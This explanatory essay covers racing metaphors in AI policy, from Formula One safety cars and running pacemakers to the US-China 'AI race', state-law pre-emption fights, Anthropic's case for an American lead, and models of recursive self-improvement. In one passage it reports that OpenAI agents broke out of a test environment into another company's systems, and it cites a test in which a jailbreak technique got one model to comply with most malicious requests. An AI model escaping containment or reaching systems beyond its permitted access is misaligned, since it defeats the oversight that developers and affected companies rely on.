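# Racing metaphors in AI policy: arms races, pacing threats, pace cars and speed limits

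## Pace cars, safety cars and pacemakers in sport

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence often describe its progress in words taken from racing. Governments and journalists speak of an AI arms race. The US Defense Department calls China its "pacing threat", meaning the rival against which it measures and plans its forces. The AI company Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts safety practices pushes its rivals to match them. In 2026, much of the newer vocabulary was about slowing down. Employees of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", others proposed speed limits, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler used Formula One's safety car as a metaphor.

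Several of these expressions come from sports with detailed rules, which differ in ways that matter when someone proposes treating AI the same way. For instance, drivers must stay behind a pace car, but runners may pass a pacemaker.

### From Indianapolis to Formula One

The pace car originated in the United States, where Carl G. Fisher, founder of the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, drove the first one at the inaugural Indianapolis 500 in 1911 because he believed a rolling start was safer than a standing one. The race has used a pace car every year since. It leads the field through warm-up laps at a controlled speed, then pulls off before the start. If an accident, debris or bad weather brings out the yellow flag, officials send the pace car back onto the track. The leader lines up behind it, and the other cars close up at reduced speed until officials show a green flag. Drivers may not race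 for position under the yellow flag, although American series deliberately change some cars' positions. In NASCAR, the main stock-car series, the first car that is a lap down gets the lap back under what fans call the "lucky dog" rule.

Formula One, the leading international series for single-seat cars, did not use a pace car or safety car in its races until 1973. That July, the British driver Roger Williamson died in his burning, overturned car at Zandvoort in the Netherlands while the other drivers kept racing past. The sport's authorities wanted a way to slow the field after a serious accident. According to 8W's motor-racing history *Probably the craziest race of the 20th century*, they borrowed the pace car from American oval tracks and tested it during practice in Austria three weeks after Williamson's death.

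The pace car's first use in a Formula One race, at the Canadian Grand Prix on 23 September 1973, went badly. The track was drying after rain, the drivers had made dozens of stops for new tyres, and hardly anyone still knew the running order when two cars collided and ambulances drove onto the circuit. The pace car was supposed to go in front of the leader, but officials sent it ahead of Howden Ganley, who did not think he was leading and made puzzled signals from his cockpit. 8W recounts that the pace car's passenger radioed three times to query the instruction, and each time the officials told him to stay ahead of Ganley. According to Motor Sport's *1973 Canadian Grand Prix race report* (1973), drivers just ahead of Ganley gained almost a whole lap by continuing at racing speed until they caught the back of the queue, while Emerson Fittipaldi, just behind Ganley, had to sit in line. Timekeepers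 needed hours to establish that Peter Revson, one of the drivers who had gained a lap, had won. The magazine's reporter accepted the result but called Fittipaldi the "moral victor".

After that, Formula One only occasionally used what it came to call the safety car. Bart-Williams (2023), in *TIMELINE*, lists its use at Monaco in 1976 and from 1981 to 1983, followed by a gap of nearly a decade before trials at the British and French races of 1992. Formula One formally adopted it for all race weekends in 1993, twenty years after the confusion in Canada.

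### The rules today

The race director, an official who is not a competitor, now decides when to send out the safety car. Under the governing body's sporting regulations, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the director may do so only if drivers or officials are in immediate physical danger on or near the track and the danger does not require stopping the race. All drivers must then slow down and form a queue behind the safety car, no more than ten car lengths apart, or twenty in poor visibility. Until they reach the queue, they must also take at least a minimum time to cover each short section of track, which works as a speed limit. A driver who goes too fast risks a penalty of five seconds or more.

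Drivers may not overtake until the safety car has left the track for the pits and they have crossed the line. The exceptions are for cars entering or leaving the pits, for passing a car with an obvious problem, and for lapped cars that the race director lets through so that they can rejoin at the back of the queue. The race director also decides when the safety car period ends. The safety car then turns off its orange lights, and the first driver in the queue sets the pace until the restart.

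The virtual safety car came later. In October 2014 Jules Bianchi suffered fatal injuries in a crash at the Japanese Grand Prix, where officials had shown yellow flags on that section of track but had not sent out the safety car. Formula One tried the new system in practice sessions at the last three races of that year and added it to the rules for 2015, as Formula 1's *FIA clarifies new virtual safety car procedures* (2015) reported. It is used for lesser dangers, and no car leads the field. Light panels round the circuit show "VSC", and every driver has to stay above a minimum time in each section of the track. Overtaking is again banned, with fewer exceptions. To end the period, the race director warns the teams, and the panels turn green between 10 and 15 seconds later.

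### What a 20-second lead is worth

The two Formula One procedures look alike to a spectator because everyone slows down and nobody passes, but they affect the leader very differently. A worked example shows how large the difference is.

Suppose driver A leads driver B by 20 seconds, with no one between them, and an accident brings out the safety car. At one Canadian Grand Prix, according to Mercedes-AMG F1's *INSIGHT*, a lap behind the safety car took about two minutes and two seconds, against one minute and 16 seconds at racing speed, or roughly 60% longer. The safety car holds A to that slower pace. B also slows, but has open road ahead and catches up until the two are at most ten car lengths apart. A Formula One car is a little over five metres long, so the gap is now some 50 metres, which a car travelling at 200 kilometres an hour covers in about a second. A has lost about 19 of the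 20 seconds without making a mistake. A third driver who was 40 seconds behind A is now about two seconds behind.

Suppose the race director calls a virtual safety car instead. Beyond the Flag's *Formula 1* (2022), a fan site's explainer, puts the required reduction at roughly 30% of normal speed in each section of track. A and B both drop to 70% of their speed at the same moment, so the distance between them stays the same, but B now takes about 28.6 seconds (20 divided by 0.7) to cover it. On the timing screens, A seems to be pulling away. Lewis Hamilton complained over the radio about a gap growing this way in Mexico in 2022, though Max Verstappen, ahead of him, had gained nothing. When the panels turn green, both drivers speed up again and the gap returns to about 20 seconds.

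When racing resumes, the gaps between cars return only approximately to what they were. RACER's *What is the difference between Virtual Safety Car and a Full Course* describes them as "roughly frozen". Drivers have to meet the minimum time only at set points, so they have some freedom in between, and when the green light comes on, one car may be on a straight and another in a slow corner. Tyre changes have a larger effect. A driver who stops while everyone else is going slowly loses less ground than usual, so if car A has already stopped and car B, behind it, has not, B can cut A's lead substantially under either procedure.

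The timing of a safety car can decide a race. At the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix, Nelson Piquet Jr. crashed on purpose to bring out the safety car shortly after his teammate Fernando Alonso had made a pit stop, and Alonso won. At the last race of 2021, in Abu Dhabi, the race director let some lapped cars past the safety car but not others. That put Verstappen directly behind Hamilton for one lap of racing, and Verstappen won the race and the world championship. The FIA rewrote the restart procedure afterwards. People still argue about how races should end. The British Grand Prix of July 2026 finished behind the safety car, with overtaking forbidden up to the line, after what Valantine (2026), in *Should F1 Safety Car finishes be abolished after Silverstone confusion?*, describes as a late change of mind.

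### Pacemakers in running

A pacemaker in athletics has nearly the opposite job, which is to help other runners go faster. Race organisers, or sometimes the athletes themselves, arrange for a runner to lead at a fast, even speed for part of the distance. The others save effort because they can shelter behind the pacemaker and don't have to judge the speed themselves. When Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile, at Oxford in 1954, Chris Brasher led the early laps, Chris Chataway then took over, and Bannister passed Chataway on the last lap.

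No official enforces a pacemaker's speed, and runners can drop back or overtake if the pace doesn't suit them. Pacemakers usually leave the race well before the finish, but one who has entered properly may continue. Paul Pilkington, hired to set the pace at the 1994 Los Angeles Marathon, kept running when he found that nobody had followed closely enough to catch him, and he won.

So "setting the pace" can mean ordering competitors to hold back or leading them along by example. Someone who talks about pacing AI may mean either.

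### How a metaphor carries assumptions

The best-known account of why such borrowings matter is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argued that people use metaphors to reason about one kind of thing in terms of another, not just to decorate speech. Their standard example is argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose arguments, and Lakoff and Johnson held that the metaphor shapes how people behave when they argue. They asked readers to imagine a culture that saw argument as a dance, whose members would try to perform it well together. Later writers in this tradition call war the source domain and argument the target domain. People apply what they know about the source to the target, often without saying so.

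A metaphor also hides parts of what it describes. Calling an argument a war draws attention to the two sides and away from the time they spend helping each other understand the question. Calling AI development a race implies that it has a course, a finishing line and a winner, and that being behind means losing. Listeners may accept these assumptions without noticing, even if the speaker never states them. Psychologists have run experiments to test how far listeners take on such assumptions. A metaphor can also become so familiar that few people still think of the sport when they hear it.

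A racing term carries assumptions about who sets the speed, who is bound by it, whether positions may change while it applies, and who may end it. When the Formula One safety car is out, the race director sets the speed for every driver and decides when the restriction ends, and drivers may hardly ever change positions. A pacemaker sets a speed that no runner has to follow. Runners may change positions, and anyone willing to run past can end the pacing. Somebody who wants a safety car for AI therefore assumes that there are officials with no car in the race, namely a race director who decides when to slow the field and stewards who punish drivers who go too fast.

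### Two developers and a dilemma

The competitors in most of these metaphors are frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the arms race and pacing threat metaphors, the competitors are countries.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. It might let an AI developer turn a lead into faster progress, whereas a racing driver who is 20 seconds ahead does not get a stronger engine for it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each developer's systems improve at a rate proportional to how good they already are, and that one developer stands at 110 on some scale and its rival at 100. By the time both have doubled, they stand at 220 and 200, and the gap has grown from 10 to 20 though neither changed its behaviour. If the better system also improves at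 a faster proportional rate, the leader's percentage advantage grows too.

The prospect of such a lead tempts developers to hurry, even those that would like everyone to go slower. Game theorists model this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Two AI developers, A and B, might similarly choose between speed and caution. Higher numbers are better for the developer concerned.

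| | B chooses caution | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses caution | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A chooses speed | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 from speed and 3 from caution. If B is fast, A gets 2 from speed and 1 from caution. A therefore does better with speed whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose speed and get 2 each, without being reckless or mistaken about the numbers, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious.

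A promise to be cautious does not help by itself, because each developer still gains by breaking it. If the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, each can respond to the other's speeding up by doing the same in the next round, and fear of that response may keep both cautious. Recursive self-improvement weakens this deterrent, because a developer that expects one fast round to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about the next.

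A penalty works even in a single round. If an outside authority takes 2 points from any developer that chooses speed, a developer facing a cautious rival gets 2 points for speed and 3 for caution. Against a fast rival, it gets 0 for speed and 1 for caution. Caution is then the better choice whatever the other developer does. Formula One's time penalties give drivers the same reason not to speed past an accident.

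## How AI development came to be called an arms race

In an arms race, rivals build up military strength, each mainly in response to the other, and no higher authority can make them slow down or stop. American politicians, officials and executives have applied the term to AI since the late 2010s, often shortening it to "the AI race" or "the race with China".

People use "arms race" for at least three competitions in AI. Some mean military AI, such as software for choosing targets, breaking into computer networks or steering swarms of drones. Others mean the commercial competition to sell chips and models to the rest of the world. Still others mean the effort to build the first system able to automate AI research, which through recursive self-improvement might give its owner a lead that nobody could close. Finishing first could decide only the third competition. Armies keep competing after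 one of them gets a new weapon, and a company can outsell its rivals for years and then lose its customers. Speakers rarely say which competition they mean, and they often warn about one while making a request about another.

### The first warnings

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. OpenAI's stated goal is AGI, or artificial general intelligence,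 which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. One official later concluded that Altman's story was a "sales pitch".

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, sets that remark beside his later support, as head of Anthropic, for keeping China behind.

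Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He said restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared reply to calls to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, flagged the phrase "AI arms race" in its 2019 report. In a later analysis, it described how the arms race had gone from an occasional talking point to a standard argument against antitrust and privacy law and for public funding of AI. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security risks of several antitrust bills. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded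 letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The argument was also factually weak, because while American lobbyists were citing China as a reason not to restrain large companies, the Chinese government was penalising Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition law. President Biden rejected the lobbyists' reasoning outright in his July 2021 executive order on competition.

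### A commission and a finish line

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In their final report, in 2021, the commissioners warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. They also called the concentration of AI in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness, but AI Now found little trace of that concern in the legislation that followed.

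Defence suppliers made a similar case on their own behalf. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI training-data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about Chinese AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies stood to gain from the race argument, though these sums don't show that it was wrong or that officials would have spent less without the lobbying.

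In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Cairo Review traces the policy to some AI safety researchers who wanted to control dangerous AI by controlling "compute", the computing hardware it needs, and to some officials who wanted to exploit "chokepoints", technologies that a rival can't easily get elsewhere. The safety researchers had been concerned about misuse by anybody, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China.

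After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fear grew in the Biden administration that China might reach AGI first. Several officials thought that AGI was close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. After interviewing Biden's senior officials, Axios reported in January 2025 that the administration had planned all its moves to stop China from getting to powerful AI first.

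Two widely read essays of 2024 developed this view. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny rivals the chips to match it, and share its benefits with countries that accepted their terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. He then started a fund that invested in energy, chip and data centre companies.

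Transformer names the research organisations CSET and RAND among the main influences on the Biden controls, and discloses that its principal funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded both.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. R1 came close to the best American models, although DeepSeek had less access to advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. On 21 January, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

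OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China*, 2025). Among other things, the company wanted a firm legal right to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would use it anyway. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek became well known.

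Other companies agreed that China was a rival but disagreed about selling it chips. Anthropic wanted to keep strict export controls, and its co-founder Jack Clark argued that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks also preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Anthropic mainly feared that chip sales would help China build very powerful AI first, while Nvidia and Sacks were concerned with market share, which the sales would increase.

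### The campaign against state AI laws

The race argument also entered the debate over whether American states could regulate AI. An early example was the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Brookings' commentary *The global AI race*, published late that year, asked in its subtitle whether Congress was "about to hand China the AI future" by passing new AI laws.

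In a submission on 13 March 2025, OpenAI then asked the White House for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law or policy that would override state laws. It argued that state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI said it aimed to neutralise the benefit China might get from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". But state laws generally apply to any company, American or foreign, that does business in the state. The extra cost would fall mostly on American companies because they have most of the American market, and it would not apply to their sales abroad.

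On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Beforehand he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Top AI CEOs to testify at Senate hearing convened by Cruz*. In his opening remarks, which appear in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he told the committee that "America has to beat China in the AI race" as a matter of both economic and national security. He offered the internet as a model. Congress had regulated it lightly in the 1990s and had stopped states from taxing access to it for what he remembered as ten years. (The original moratorium, of 1998, ran for three years, and Congress later extended it.)

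The witnesses largely agreed with him. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said that "we must continue to run faster". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Su and Smith were describing a commercial competition, to which Cruz had added the stakes of a military one. Altman, who had welcomed regulation before Congress two years earlier, now said that a requirement to vet AI systems before release would be "disastrous", though he supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

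Two weeks later, on 22 May, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). The ban covered far more than the testing of frontier models. States were also legislating on issues such as children's safety online and the imitation of people's voices and faces, and a rule against copying a singer's voice seems unlikely to affect the military balance with China.

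Senate rules allow only budget measures in such a bill, so Cruz's committee rewrote the ban in June as a condition attached to $500 million for broadband and other infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, still objected. Musicians in Nashville, in her state, were worried about AI copies of their work. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for children's online safety and people's names and likenesses. A coalition of 140 mostly left-leaning groups replied that the vague wording would still let technology companies challenge "nearly any state law in court", as Perrigo and Chow reported in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also lobbied Blackburn to protect states' rights. She withdrew from the compromise.

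On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that he may have done so by mistake, since it was after four in the morning. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Republicans who supported the moratorium gave up once they saw they lacked the votes. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had wanted the moratorium, responded that the United States was "in a global race" and should not "shackle its AI companies" with conflicting state rules, StateScoop reported.

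Most of the senators who defeated the ban had not disputed that there was a race. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, told the May hearing "I'm all for winning", and then co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment. She wanted to win through research funding, technical standards and export rules. Blackburn said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it passed protections of its own. Talk of China had helped to get the ban through the House, but it did not persuade people who saw a more immediate danger to children or musicians.

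### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks after the vote, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its national AI strategy, titled "Winning the Race". Trump presented it at a summit whose hosts included the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), as the strategy is also called, opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compares this to the space race, and calls victory imperative. The space race was a more convenient comparison than an arms race because America won it, most people remember it with pride, and it had a recognisable finish in the Moon landing of 1969.

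The plan sets no such finish line for the AI race. According to its introduction, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Sacks said that "in order to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025), and elsewhere he defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The Trump administration therefore had the same rival as the Biden administration but a different goal, and it changed policy to match. Officials promised faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies, though they also wanted better enforcement of chip controls.

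Under the plan, federal agencies should also not direct AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", though the policy is not meant to interfere with "prudent laws". In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The plan does recommend some safety work: research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government testing of the most capable models for national security risks.

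Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Some China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing towards AGI at all.

### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the fullest recent argument for an American lead, though the company also warns about racing. The paper compares two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, China is only a few months behind, as Anthropic thought it was when it wrote the paper.

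Anthropic's military argument is that a new AI capability can spread through an army much faster than a new ship or aircraft. Whoever controls a model that is better at finding software flaws or coordinating drones could put it to use "in weeks, not years". Anthropic's example was its own Mythos Preview, which it had given to selected partners in April. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

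Anthropic holds that the countries that build the best AI systems will decide how everyone develops and uses them, and that elected governments should have that responsibility. Its strongest argument is about authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI might do the work instead, "enabling automated repression on a far greater scale". Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an early version, because Chinese state agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data there to surveil ethnic minorities. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously has reason to care which countries lead in AI, even if there is never a war.

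Critics say that racing makes developers careless. In the paper, Anthropic agrees that a "neck-and-neck" race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments afraid to regulate, but it concludes that the remedy is a bigger lead. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

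To widen the lead, Anthropic asked Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, punish "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on answers harvested from a rival's, and promote exports of American AI. All of these would help Anthropic's business. The company thinks the lead would also sustain itself, since more compute allows more experiments and AI systems will increasingly help build their successors. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic objects to the word "race", which it says gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", and prefers to describe a continuing contest for advantage. Yet its paper calls AI leadership "in large part a race for compute".

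A lead over China would give American AI companies time for safety work only if something also stopped them from using that time to go faster. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If he is right, the two companies would keep racing each other even if China were two years behind.

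Critics also expect China to react to the controls. The Cairo Review argues that worldwide safety rules can't work without Chinese participation, which the controls make harder to obtain. If Beijing thought an American company was close to AGI, it might even be tempted to attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go better from a position of strength. It is unclear from China's past behaviour how it would react. China responded to American controls in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, but by late 2026 it was also preparing to talk about AI safety.

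### "We can't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the administration's most prominent advocate of staying ahead. In June 2026 he said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September some of the people building AI wanted to slow down. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some of its development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

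Two days later Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent's reasoning resembles that of developer A in the prisoner's dilemma, who does better by going fast if B is going fast. But that result depends on the payoffs. In the earlier example, two fast developers got 2 points each. Suppose the risk of losing control of the AI lowers that to 0. Against a fast rival, A would then get 0 from speed and 1 from caution, and should slow down even if B does not. Bessent's "nothing else matters" implies that falling behind is the worst outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and on that view losing control together could easily be worse. Bessent also predicted that China won't pause, but a Chinese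 official could justify not stopping by making the same prediction about the US.

Bessent nevertheless planned for the US and Chinese governments to warn each other of AI emergencies, Brown (2026) reported on 3 October in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. In November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the countries would go on competing but needed to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Neither the warning system nor the dialogue would limit how fast either country could develop AI.

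## Whether AI competition has the structure of a race

AI development is a race only if it has a finish line, the first to cross it wins a prize the others can't have, and going faster lengthens a lead. Companies and governments can behave like racers even if none of this is true. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, would call the situation an arms race only if going fast benefited even someone purely selfish, and she is not convinced that it does. When Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, he was assuming that a lead in AI would last and be worth almost any risk.

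### Finish lines and prizes

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that most important technologies had no winner. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or did not, and nobody could build a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroyed half a city. When the United States built stealth bombers, by contrast, its rivals had slightly worse planes. Alexander expected AI to be like the stealth bomber, so that a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none.

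He complained that many people contradict themselves by dismissing the dangers of AI because it is just another technology, then refusing to slow down because losing the race would be a disaster. But he conceded that a lead could decide a badly timed war, and a small lead may matter more in AI than in aircraft. An attacker whose model was slightly better at finding software flaws, as Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, could do a lot of damage before the other side caught up.

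The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that military AI has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but armies keep acquiring new AI capabilities and rivals keep copying them. A country could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so openly. Such a strategy might also fail, because many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them.

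Arbel and Tokson see little chance of a lasting commercial victory. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes it hard to leave, but most AI products don't work this way. Users can switch to a cheaper or faster model, and the leading companies change places on the leaderboards every month. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they compare it to a lead in any other industry, such as medicines or cars, which governments weigh against the harm of leaving that industry unregulated.

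Companies have a reason to hurry even if there is no finish line, though. A company that has the best model for six months earns extra revenue during that time, which it can spend on its next model. This ordinary competition can push companies to cut corners.

### Whether going faster lengthens a lead

Unlike a runner, an AI developer that speeds up often makes its rivals faster too, because its discoveries spread. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's freely available Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own.

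Releasing a model can help competitors even if the developer keeps its methods secret. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But Arbel and Tokson point out that the release proved the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. If they are right, followers can get the leader's results for less money because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments.

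In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first exceeds the new dangers created by hurrying. He argues that giving up safety rules would be a bad bargain even for someone who wants to win, so his argument does not depend on showing that the race is imaginary.

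He cites evidence against a lasting lead from a website where users compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

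The test scores probably exaggerate the convergence, because two models that both approach full marks can't have very different scores. The time lag is a better measure. R1 came about four months after o1, and in May 2026 Anthropic thought China was still only a few months behind. By these rough measures, the gap neither closed nor widened much during more than a year of rapid progress in both countries.

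Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. Both require expensive factories and skills that engineers can't easily write down. Arbel and Tokson contrast them with AI, which spreads through papers, online access and researchers who change jobs. But AI developers need advanced chips, and chipmakers need lithography machines, so AI depends on a technology in which leads last. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Abiri adds that chip shortages forced those companies to become more efficient. How long an American lead lasts therefore depends partly on whether better methods can keep making up for a shortage of chips.

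Abiri also doubts that regulation slows companies much. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. How much a company slows down surely depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a large developer very little time, while a limit on training would slow it down by design.

### What recursive self-improvement would change

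The strongest reply to these objections is that AI could soon do the research that improves AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses his argument. Alexander allows for this possibility, writing that if progress became fast enough, people might go to bed with China six months ahead and wake up to find it had nuclear fusion and starships.

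A model by the economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps to show what acceleration does to a lead. Gan measures capability on an index, F, that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

where θ is a constant. An AI at the top of the index makes research ten times as productive as one at the bottom. Computing capacity also doubles every six months, although quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its speed. Gan assumes that the whole journey takes 18 months at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of the index then takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

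If a rival follows the same path three months behind, Gan's equation puts the leader at 0.29 after a year and the rival at 0.18. After 18 months the leader reaches 1, the level at which an AI outperforms every human scientist, while the rival is at 0.49. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap between their scores has grown from 0.11 to 0.51.

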